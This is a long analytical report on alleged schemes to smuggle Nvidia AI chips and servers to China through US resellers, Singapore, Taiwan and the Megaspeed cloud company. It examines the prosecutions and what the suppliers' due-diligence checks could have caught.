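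On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. Two days later an undercover agent went there and saw the chips being relabelled, and BIS then removed the goods. The smugglers thought the agent had stolen them. One of the smugglers' contacts offered $1 million to get the goods back if his side could inspect them first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. Surveillance cameras recorded the team opening SANDKYAN boxes and comparing the contents with photographs that showed Nvidia labels. The $1 million then arrived in a government-controlled bank account.

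The inspection is strong evidence that whoever sent the team knew the boxes did not hold adapters, but weaker evidence that each inspector knew where the chips were going. On Yuan's own knowledge, Fox alleges that a co-conspirator told Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, and that Yuan agreed. Fox also alleges that the network stored a different batch of chips at Yuan's company before exporting it. An employee who is helping investigators said Yuan told him not to put fake labels on that batch, because they would look suspicious.

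Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They had received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026, but The Wire China's account from March 2026 mentions no sentence. By then, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

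### Janford Realtor and a supplier who is also a defendant

In November 2025 prosecutors charged Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, Cham "Tony" Li, Jing "Harry" Chen and Brian Raymond with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reports that Ho, Chen and Li identified customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second American company that prosecutors do not name.

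Prosecutors allege that Raymond was the supplier. He owned an electronics company in Alabama, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Bitworks, a distributor of AMD, Nvidia and other products. Tom's Hardware writes that Bitworks acquired the hardware legally and then sold it to Janford. It also calls Raymond the leader of the operation, which the Justice Department's release does not. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that Raymond allegedly received $2 million from Janford. That would be about half of the $3.89 million that prosecutors say the group received in wires from China.

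The indictment alleges four exports. The first two took 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. Maruccia's article says the H200s reached China, which contradicts the release. Prosecutors mention falsified paperwork, fake contracts and lies about the destination, but no relabelling, and they do not explain how they learned of the case.

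Ho faces four counts of violating the export control law, apparently one for each export, and Raymond faces two, so prosecutors may connect Raymond with only some of the shipments. Other sellers may have supplied the rest, and Maruccia refers to payments to "Raymond and other sellers". If any of the others acted in good faith, they sold AI chips to a company whose name described it as a realtor, or to a second company that placed the order. Nobody has published what they asked the buyer.

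Raymond was moving from consultant to employee at Corvex, an AI cloud company, when agents arrested him. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn the job offer. Raymond did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Earthmade Computer and suppliers without names

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. The Justice Department accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China from 2023 to 2024 (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In the same release, an FBI official said he allegedly sold them to the Chinese government.

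Lui and his co-conspirators allegedly gave manufacturers false documents that named end users in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which shipments needed no licence at the time. Freight forwarders then allegedly sent the servers on to China. Prosecutors have not described any relabelling in this case. There was less need for it than in the Houston case, where chips left New York under false descriptions, because servers could be shipped to Kuala Lumpur accurately labelled.

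The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one transaction from the indictment. Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, an ordinary price. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The newspaper does not explain the exchange. The official may have been making enquiries, since people who divert goods do not usually tell the government of a transit country.

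Prosecutors also cite bank records showing that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). A company that operates AI servers would normally pay for them itself, or through a bank or leasing firm, so payment by a shipping company is unusual. But the money went to Earthmade, and its suppliers probably never saw the transfers.

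The Justice Department has not said who made the servers. Kovar found that Earthmade's website offered mostly Supermicro-based machines and a single Dell model. This is weak evidence of the supplier, because a reseller can buy hardware it does not advertise. According to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*, Nvidia told Bloomberg that the case showed smuggling to be "a losing proposition" and that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. Nvidia did not claim in the quoted remarks to have helped with this case.

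Lui first appeared in court on the day of his arrest. The court file listed no lawyer for him when the Los Angeles Times checked, and the paper could not reach him.

A ruling that excluded key evidence could weaken one of these prosecutions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) mentions the ruling but does not identify the evidence or which of five cases it affects. The five include the Houston, Tampa, Los Angeles and Super Micro cases.

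### The red flags in force at the time

On 13 May 2025, three days after the New Jersey tip, BIS issued chip guidance that warned about new buyers, residential addresses and data centers short of power. Nearly all the sales in the three cases came earlier, so the sellers could not have consulted the guidance when they made them. Lui's alleged conduct ended in 2024, Janford's completed exports ended in January 2025, and Hsu stopped buying in the month the guidance appeared. BIS's customer-check duties began in November 2026.

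But BIS had long ago attached a more general list of red flags to the regulations. The list includes a customer with little or no business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge also applied throughout. The older list is the fairer standard for judging what the sellers did, though the 2025 list is more useful for checking whether the signs BIS now emphasises would have exposed these buyers.

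A seller can violate the EAR even when its customer is an American company. The rules forbid selling a controlled item while knowing that an illegal export is about to follow, wherever the buyer takes delivery. A domestic seller without that knowledge faces much less legal risk.

### What Lenovo could have checked

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. That is at least partly right on the public facts, because Hsu has admitted his crimes and he lied to the compliance team about both end users. The description fits the first order better than the second. Lenovo handed over the goods in North Carolina both times, but the declared user for the second order was in Thailand, so Lenovo had reason to expect an export.

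Suppliers could have found several warning signs. Hao Global had no trading history, which matches the older list's flag about business background and would also have matched the 2025 flag about buyers with no chips before October 2022. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying the company had "virtually no assets or resources". A search of the corporate register might have falsely reassured suppliers, since the company was ten years old on paper. Asking for accounts or past customers, or visiting the office, would have worked better.

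Lenovo also had reason to question the product, because an AI company that wants to run models usually buys complete servers, while bare baseboards mostly go to firms that build servers. Lenovo could have asked who would assemble the machines for the declared users, and where. At roughly ten kilowatts per eight-chip server, the 300 boards in the second order would have drawn about three megawatts before cooling. A genuine operator in Thailand could have produced a power contract or named a data center. If Hsu had borrowed the name of a real Thai company, a call to a number Lenovo found itself might have ended the deal.

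Lenovo was not in a position to see the rest of the scheme. Gong's workers allegedly changed the labels after the boxes left North Carolina, exporters later filed the false descriptions, and the money from China went through intermediaries in several countries to Hao Global, not Lenovo.

The public record does not establish whether Lenovo was at fault. Lenovo did question Hsu, who lied in his answers. He may also have supplied forged documents that would have satisfied a careful reader, in which case Lenovo was deceived. Or a compliance officer may have written down "AI company, Thailand" and released the boards, which could be carelessness or wilful blindness, depending on what the officer suspected. Prosecutors have not charged Lenovo, which says it has fully cooperated with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks its role deserves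 more scrutiny. He asked, "should they have been doing better due diligence?"

### Suppliers in the Tampa and Los Angeles cases

The Tampa case has the clearest red flag of the three. A company with a realtor's name ordering AI chips is close to BIS's example of a small bakery ordering lasers. An honest distributor in Raymond's place should have asked why a property firm wanted 400 A100s, and a web search would probably have shown that it had no data center.

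Prosecutors accuse Raymond of supplying the chips for illegal export as part of the conspiracy, not of missing that sign. If the charge is true, a list of warnings would not have helped him, and it is more useful to ask what the companies that sold the hardware to Bitworks could have noticed. They dealt with a distributor that already carried Nvidia products and whose owner worked in the industry, so an order for accelerators fitted its business. Nothing published so far suggests that they had reason to doubt him. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made the ten supercomputers, but it is not clear that it dealt with Bitworks directly, let alone that it had heard of Janford.

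Earthmade's suppliers are harder to judge, partly because nobody has named them. Earthmade was a reseller with a catalogue, and it bought common models at ordinary prices for countries that needed no licence. The indictment describes false documents, which suggests that Lui deceived the manufacturers. Still, if any of those documents named a Malaysian shipping company as the final recipient, the older list's flag about freight forwarders applied, and a manufacturer that shipped anyway would have to explain why. The published accounts do not give the names on the forms.

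The volume of orders may have been the better clue. At $281,000 a server, $300 million would have bought more than 1,000 machines. If Lui spread his orders over several makers, each would have seen a moderately good customer. If he bought most of the servers from one, that maker sold perhaps 1,000 of them for use in Southeast Asia through a small California firm. That many working AI servers produce a steady flow of faults and repair requests, so it would have been odd for the maker's support staff to receive none from Malaysia and Singapore.

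### Did the orders look lawful?

Sellers have a reasonable defence. Each order was small by the standards of the trade. Lenovo's infrastructure business had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, and the entire $160 million that Hsu planned to spend would have been less than one per cent of that. The buyers were American companies, the paperwork named permitted destinations, and the prices were normal. If no red flag appears, BIS lets a seller rely on what its customer says. Closer scrutiny of every small reseller would cost money and fall mostly on honest ones. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that sellers should do more due diligence, but that eliminating smuggling altogether would not be a cost-effective goal.

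Nvidia's spokesperson called building data centers from smuggled parts "a nonstarter" because the systems are complex and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. Heim agrees that schemes of this size are unlikely to supply a cluster for frontier AI, but he says a few thousand chips could still serve research institutions or military users that run simulations on smaller clusters. BIS gives military use as its reason for the controls.

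The argument from small orders judges an order only by the size of the seller. Hao Global's first purchase, at $10.8 million, was enormous for a company that had not traded in ten years. The papers were complete but not valid, because the customer had made up the important part. Grunewald's impression is that many smugglers are opportunists, some with a legitimate trading business, who find that reselling chips is very profitable. Such people place modest orders with tidy papers, so a seller that relaxes when it sees both will miss most of them.

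The reply is strongest against Lenovo, because the doubtful facts concerned its own customer and would have taken little effort to check before a $55.6 million sale. It is much weaker against Earthmade's suppliers. A phone call to Earthmade in the City of Industry would have reached a real computer company with a plausible order. Someone would have had to ask for the 27 servers in Kuala Lumpur to find out that they were gone, and the manufacturer's customer was in California.

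## Singapore and Taiwan: prosecuting false statements about the end user

In the Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles cases, the main offence is an export that US law forbids. Singapore and Taiwan cannot prosecute violations of the EAR, which are not part of their law, but they can prosecute false statements. A buyer who lies on an end-user statement in Singapore or Taiwan may commit fraud or forgery, whether or not the export also breaks a local rule.

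In Singapore, prosecutors accuse buyers of deceiving the server makers. In Taiwan, prosecutors also accuse employees of Nvidia, Super Micro, a distributor and a data-center operator of helping a buyer. No verdict had been reported in either case by mid-November 2026.

### Aperia's purchases in Singapore

On 27 February 2025 the Singapore Police Force (2025) announced fraud charges against three men, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Alan Wei was chief executive of Aperia Group, whose companies include a cloud business, and Aaron Woon was the group's head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, controlled Luxuriate Your Life. An anonymous tip had started the inquiry.

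The early charge sheets named Dell and Super Micro as the deceived suppliers. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the men had allegedly promised that only the authorised recipient would get the servers. In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) added Asus. The charges now allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told the three suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors also charged three Aperia companies, because the executives had allegedly made the statements on their behalf.

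Li allegedly told a different lie. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that he twice told Super Micro in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life, which would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. Leasing is an ordinary business, so a supplier would have had little reason to find this odd.

The servers went from the suppliers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reports that it was not clear whether Malaysia was the final destination, and officials have said only that the machines may contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors do not need to settle either point to prove this kind of fraud. They have to show that Aperia was not going to be the end user and that the defendants knew it. They may be able to do this with emails and invoices in Singapore, without help from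 Malaysia or China.

Press reports have put the value of the whole case near US$390 million, but a smaller sum is easier to tie to specific charges. Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 12 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two companies where he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, for more than US$100 million in total. If the total was close to US$100 million, the average server cost about US$109,000, well under half of what Greg Lui allegedly paid for each of his H100 machines in the Los Angeles case. Many of the servers were therefore probably cheaper models, and some may not have held restricted chips at all.

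The charges against Shi and the two companies extend the fraud case to Aperia's customers. Prosecutors treat a server that Aperia obtained by lying as the proceeds of a crime. Anyone who buys it with reasonable grounds to believe it is criminal proceeds commits a separate offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Shi faces 41 counts, apparently one for each transaction. The "reasonable grounds" test resembles the broad part of the EAR's definition of knowledge, so without applying US export law, Singapore can prosecute a buyer who avoided asking questions.

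Wei and his companies are contesting every charge. In a statement published by The Straits Times in July, their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said that the deals required compliance in several jurisdictions. US chip rules changed more than once between November 2023 and February 2025, which could explain some confusion about what needed a licence, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that Aperia named the wrong end user. Aperia might do better to argue about what "end user" means for a cloud company. A firm that owns servers and rents out computing on them could honestly call itself the end user, but a firm that sold 917 servers to two other companies would find it hard to justify that claim.

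Prosecutors also accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million (around US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house. The Independent Singapore's *Singaporean tech company CEO charged over alleged S$38M money laundering* reports that the court adjourned the Aperia cases in July for further pre-trial conferences. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### The 130 servers in the Keelung indictment

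The Taiwanese case concerns 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which are newer than the H100s and H200s in the American reseller cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted eight people for breach of trust and forgery. They charged a ninth in a related case about money taken from a distributor, so some press reports give eight defendants and others nine.

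Five of the eight worked for established companies, according to Focus Taiwan. Chang was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, and Lin and Wang were sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch. Lu was chief executive of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors, and Tsai was a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out server space. The other three are the president of the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, and the heads of a trading company and a customs clearance firm. The person in charge of Flying Tiger is a fugitive.

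Prosecutors say Nvidia and Super Micro sell these servers only to buyers on a list that Nvidia has approved. Buyers must declare the end user and end use and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales and technical staff from both companies must visit the site. Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger got onto the list, but they allege that it planned from early 2025 to resell the servers for profit.

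聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the most detailed account of what followed. From July 2025, Lin allegedly explained Super Micro's review process to Flying Tiger so it could prepare the right papers. Lu arranged for Albatron to buy the servers and advance the money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's funds came from. Tsai made it look as though Flying Tiger was renting a working server room at Chief Telecom.

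On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president signed Super Micro's declaration, naming Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation, and promising not to export to parties under US sanctions. Two days later Chang, Lin and Lu visited Chief Telecom with colleagues from Nvidia and Super Micro who, prosecutors say, knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as its lease. The defendants allegedly hid that the rented space lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, and Super Micro approved the sale.

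Flying Tiger's original buyer then ran out of money. 聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its place on Nvidia's list if the purchase fell through, so it found a Chinese buyer through Albatron. Wang, the other Super Micro sales manager, was not part of the plan at first. He had a friend with a customer in China, and he noticed in Super Micro's internal system that Albatron had servers. He worked out what Lin was doing and, instead of reporting it, allegedly demanded a share for his friend's customer.

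Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China between January and April 2026, 16 of them directly, 50 through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. When the customs clearance agent tried to send them to Japan, customs officers grew suspicious and demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. The agent allegedly supported his application with a false document made by pasting together pages from Super Micro's website.

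Coast guard officers investigating drug smuggling came across the agent's false export papers, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, and searches began on 20 May 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Taiwan charges nine people for smuggling high-end AI servers to China* reports that Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. The company may well have helped investigators identify them, but according to these reports, the coast guard and customs discovered the diversion, not either company's export controls.

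In the embezzlement case, the ninth defendant, a friend of Lin's who ran an electronics company, allegedly issued four invoices to Albatron for installing, wiring and configuring B300 servers, though his company had done none of this work. Prosecutors say the invoices concealed about NT$39 million (around US$1.4 million) taken from Albatron. The paid invoices could also have misled an auditor checking whether the servers had been installed.

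Lu confessed and cooperated, and prosecutors have asked the court for a light sentence. They want the five-year maximum for Chang, Lin, Wang and the trader. Chief Telecom said in June that it had never been involved in anything illegal and would investigate its staff.

### Who the victim is

Suppliers are the alleged victims in both countries, but under different offences. Singapore's charge combines section 424B of the Penal Code, on fraud by false representation, with section 109, on abetment. Aperia's executives allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus to buy the goods. In Taiwan, breach of trust applies to someone who manages another party's affairs and betrays that duty at the other party's expense. The alleged victims are mainly Nvidia and Super Micro, whose own staff are among the accused. The false papers are treated as forgery. The three defendants in the embezzlement case face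 a separate charge of aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, for allegedly taking Albatron's assets.

Sending a chip to China is not itself one of these offences. Taiwan has its own export rules, which is why customs could ask for a permit, but the reported charges there do not include exporting without one. Singapore Customs was also looking at possible import and export offences in February 2025, but the charges reported since then have been for fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering.

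The Taiwanese charge raises a question about harm, because Albatron advanced the money and Super Micro presumably received its full price. It also paid Lin and Wang bonuses of more than NT$1 million and NT$2 million for completing the orders. Prosecutors allege other losses, saying the defendants undermined the companies' control over their products and hurt their reputations and share prices. Customs also began inspecting the companies' exports, which delayed deliveries and left the companies owing penalties to customers. Except for the loss of control, most of this damage came from the discovery of the scheme. If nobody had noticed, Super Micro would have sold 130 servers at a profit. A defence lawyer could use this point, although a court may accept that losing control over restricted goods is sufficient harm.

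A false-statement charge also depends on the seller having asked who the end user is. If Dell had shipped to Aperia without requesting an end-user statement, there would have been no false statement about the end user to prosecute. The case is equally strong whether the supplier checks every line of the form or files it unread. The charges are therefore good evidence that the suppliers asked, but almost no evidence of what they did with the answers.

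Prosecutors in Singapore have accused none of the suppliers of wrongdoing, The Edge Singapore reports. This is weak evidence that the suppliers were diligent, because a Singaporean prosecutor has no reason to ask whether Dell resolved a red flag under a US regulation. The defence might ask, since evidence that a salesperson knew where the servers were going would make it harder to show that the supplier was deceived. If the cases go to trial, Dell, Super Micro and Asus may have to explain how they approved Aperia over fifteen months.

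The same facts could make the seller liable under US law, because the EAR apply to controlled servers in Taiwan as well as in California. If Lin and Wang knew that the machines were going to China, as prosecutors allege, BIS could attribute that knowledge to Super Micro, even if the company is a victim in the Keelung case.

### What the site visit missed

Keelung prosecutors said that the defendants were "fully aware" of the two companies' "rigorous internal control procedures", according to Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors have an interest in describing the controls this way, because stricter rules make the defendants' betrayal clearer. The rules were strict on paper, and Nvidia and Super Micro sent people to see the room, which is more than any supplier is known to have done in the three American reseller cases.

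An alert visitor could have found faults in both the papers and the room. A price quotation, unlike a lease, does not show that a tenant has agreed to pay. At ten kilowatts or more each, 130 servers would have needed at least 1.3 megawatts before cooling, and a technician could have asked Chief Telecom how much power the rented area had. Tsai might have lied, but it would have been harder for him to control what someone else at the company said or what a visitor saw of the power supply. The visitors who did not know about the plan may have relied on Chang and Lin, who had brought them the customer.

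Super Micro also had a chance to check after the sale. It delivered the servers in batches of two, 64 and 64. Flying Tiger allegedly exported the first 66 in January and February 2026, and the press accounts of the indictment describe only the September visit. If the last batch went out after February, a second visit would have shown that the earlier servers were gone, and Super Micro could have withheld the remaining 64. Wang could see from entries in the company's internal system that something was wrong, and a compliance employee who was not seeking a share could have checked the same entries.

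Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance programme and urged it to improve, according to yam News' *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (2026). The indictment makes that criticism awkward, because prosecutors call Chang, a manager at Nvidia, the central figure. They say he hid that Flying Tiger lacked money and that a Chinese company had made the payments, and pressed Nvidia to approve the order before the review was finished.

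Nvidia disputes this. It told Bloomberg that a thorough investigation had found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion by staff at other companies, according to 世界新聞網's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*. Nvidia's account would reflect worse on its review process than the prosecutors' account, under which Nvidia could say that one manager misled it. It would mean that Chang acted in good faith and still approved a customer that had a quotation for a lease and too little power for its order.

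## Megaspeed: a large data-center customer that restricted inspections

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge than Flying Tiger, which had to make one server room look convincing for one visit. Megaspeed seems to have been a real operator, with subsidiaries in several countries and contracts for a lot of data-center space. Nobody has publicly proved that it sent any chips to China. By early December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. But Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and BIS put it on the Entity List in November 2026.

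### From cloud customer to the no-sale list

Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a cloud customer in 2023. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up what the Department of Justice calls suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not say what the inspection found.

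Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the listing in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. The investigators' request had reached Nvidia only weeks before, so it may have influenced Teter as much as the blocked inspections did.

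Nvidia was following BIS's guidance on unresolved red flags from June 2025, but its conduct in the months before that is harder to defend. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". A supplier that knows of an export-control inquiry into a customer has a reason to inspect that customer early and thoroughly. However, an investigation does not prove anything, and officials may have told Nvidia little about what they suspected. They may even have preferred that sales continue, to avoid alerting Megaspeed.

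### What a visit shows when the operator chooses the boxes

Suppose an inspector visits a warehouse with 1,000 boxes, 100 of which hold no working server. If the inspector picks 30 boxes at random and tests the contents, the chance that all 30 hold working servers is about 4 per cent (0.9^30), so even a short visit would probably reveal that servers are missing. If the operator picks the 30 boxes, the chance of discovering this is close to zero. The operator could have sent the other 970 servers to China and still pass, because the visit would show only that 30 servers were in the building that day.

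A partial refusal falls between these cases. Suppose the inspector picks 50 boxes at random and the operator lets him open 45, all of which hold working servers. If the five refused boxes are full, there may be no shortfall. If they are empty, the shortfall is about 10 per cent, or 100 servers across the whole warehouse, worth about $24 million at the roughly $244,000 per eight-chip server that Megaspeed's own records imply. The 45 good boxes do not show that the other five are full, because the operator knows what is in each box and would refuse to open the empty ones.

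An honest operator can have reasons to refuse an inspection. Another client may own the equipment, or the operator may not want a supplier handling machines it has sealed for a customer. The inspector can usually test these explanations by asking to see the same serial numbers again once the machines are running. If the operator refuses that too, the ordinary explanations no longer apply.

Boxed servers are also weaker evidence than servers installed in racks, and both alleged stagings in the Super Micro case took place in warehouses. A server that is running in a rack and reports its serial number over the network is much harder to fake, but an inspection still shows only where it was that day.

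It is not clear what right Nvidia had to insist on opening the boxes. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded some of its largest hardware purchases as coming from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Nvidia would not have been the seller in those deals, so any right to inspect would have had to come from a separate agreement with Megaspeed or from Nvidia's terms with Aivres. The investigators' request for records of "direct or indirect" sales fits a customer that bought through others.

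### Sites and subsidiaries that a seller may miss

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, so they need to know which companies are connected to a customer. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* sets out how the companies around Megaspeed are related. Swiftdata, in Singapore, is Megaspeed's parent. Speedmatrix is its Malaysian subsidiary, and PT Megaspeed International is Indonesian, although BIS listed it under Malaysia. Megaspeed named another Malaysian company, MSFusion, as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that MSFusion denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed. Even if a seller had an accurate ownership chart in 2024, it would have been out of date by 2026.

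An operator with several sites can show inspectors the same servers twice. If Nvidia's staff visit Johor on Tuesday and Bangkok on Friday, the operator can truck the machines from one site to the other in between. Visiting both sites on the same day would expose this, and so would recording serial numbers, unless someone has moved the labels.

An operator with several sites can also explain missing machines by saying they are at another site. Sometimes that will be true, because honest companies routinely move equipment between subsidiaries. Megaspeed's records include a $44 million internal agreement for 200 servers with H200 chips. To check the explanation, an inspector needs a complete list of sites with the serial numbers at each one, and the operator normally compiles that list.

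The official check in June 2025 had a similar limit, because Speedmatrix's equipment was in Malaysia, where Singapore's police have no authority and BIS would have needed the Malaysian government's consent. On 13 November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. Malaysia has required permits for moving high-performance US chips out of the country only since July 2025, so customs may have less complete records of earlier shipments.

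According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. The data center belongs to YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, which called reports that its sites had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". If The New York Times is right, a visitor to the data center would have found genuine servers running, and would have had to check who was paying for them to learn of Alibaba's involvement.

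### Where the $13.3 billion comes from

Reports on Megaspeed often value its deals at $13.3 billion, a figure from internal company documents that Reuters reviewed and described on 1 December 2026. AsiaOne's version of the story, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), gives the same sum in Singapore dollars. The documents cover 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*, which carries Reuters' breakdown. Because the amounts include deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, they don't add up to the value of chips bought, let alone chips diverted.

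Reuters itemised the largest entries in the $13.3 billion total, and they are of several kinds. Deposits and service agreements with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, add up to about $5.6 billion. Speedmatrix's listed orders from Aivres come to about $2.5 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Data-center leases and proposals in Malaysia account for about $1.9 billion, and agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries for more than $300 million.

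The total probably counts some machines twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it rented them out. Speedmatrix recorded a $547 million order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 "computing modules". The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers from Aivres and rented them to Alibaba's subsidiary.

Computing capacity suggests a second match. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $3.2 million each, these were probably full racks of 72 chips. Apex's supplementary agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules, about what one such rack can do at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. The racks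 were therefore very likely the ones Speedmatrix had promised to Apex, with delivery due by 28 February 2026.

Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list a month before the order. A no-sale list that covers only Nvidia's own sales would not stop a server maker from filling an order with chips that it already had. Nvidia can also restrict whom server makers sell to. In the Keelung case, prosecutors say, Super Micro could sell certain servers only to buyers that Nvidia had approved. It is not public whether Nvidia applied a similar rule to Aivres or whether Aivres delivered the 249 racks. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who used the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have required.

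Aivres itself has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over concerns about China's military modernisation, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. These links are not evidence that Aivres did anything wrong, but if Nvidia relied on Aivres to judge Speedmatrix, it was relying on a company that also deserved some scrutiny.

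Megaspeed's Singapore company also signed a smaller, $42 million supplement for 166 units with H800 chips, about $253,000 each. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and US rules barred it from China in October 2023. A Singaporean cloud company could buy the better H100 at the time, and Speedmatrix paid slightly less per server for it. Megaspeed may have taken leftover H800 stock because it was available quickly, and the supplement may have covered other costs. Even so, a seller had reason to ask which of Megaspeed's customers wanted a chip made for China.

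In other respects the records look like those of a working business. The H100 and H200 orders from Aivres come to about 6,500 servers, which would draw roughly 65 megawatts before cooling. An agreement from May 2025 with a YTL company covers 96 megawatts over seven years for $897 million. At least on paper, Megaspeed would have passed the power check that Company-1 or Flying Tiger would have failed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked whether Nvidia was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", but that description fits Megaspeed poorly if the agreement is genuine. A large, real operator can still divert a small share of its servers, and a power contract would not show it.

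### Servers as collateral

Alibaba's subsidiary, Apex, was a customer of Speedmatrix. The Business Times reports that Apex also financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex as collateral.

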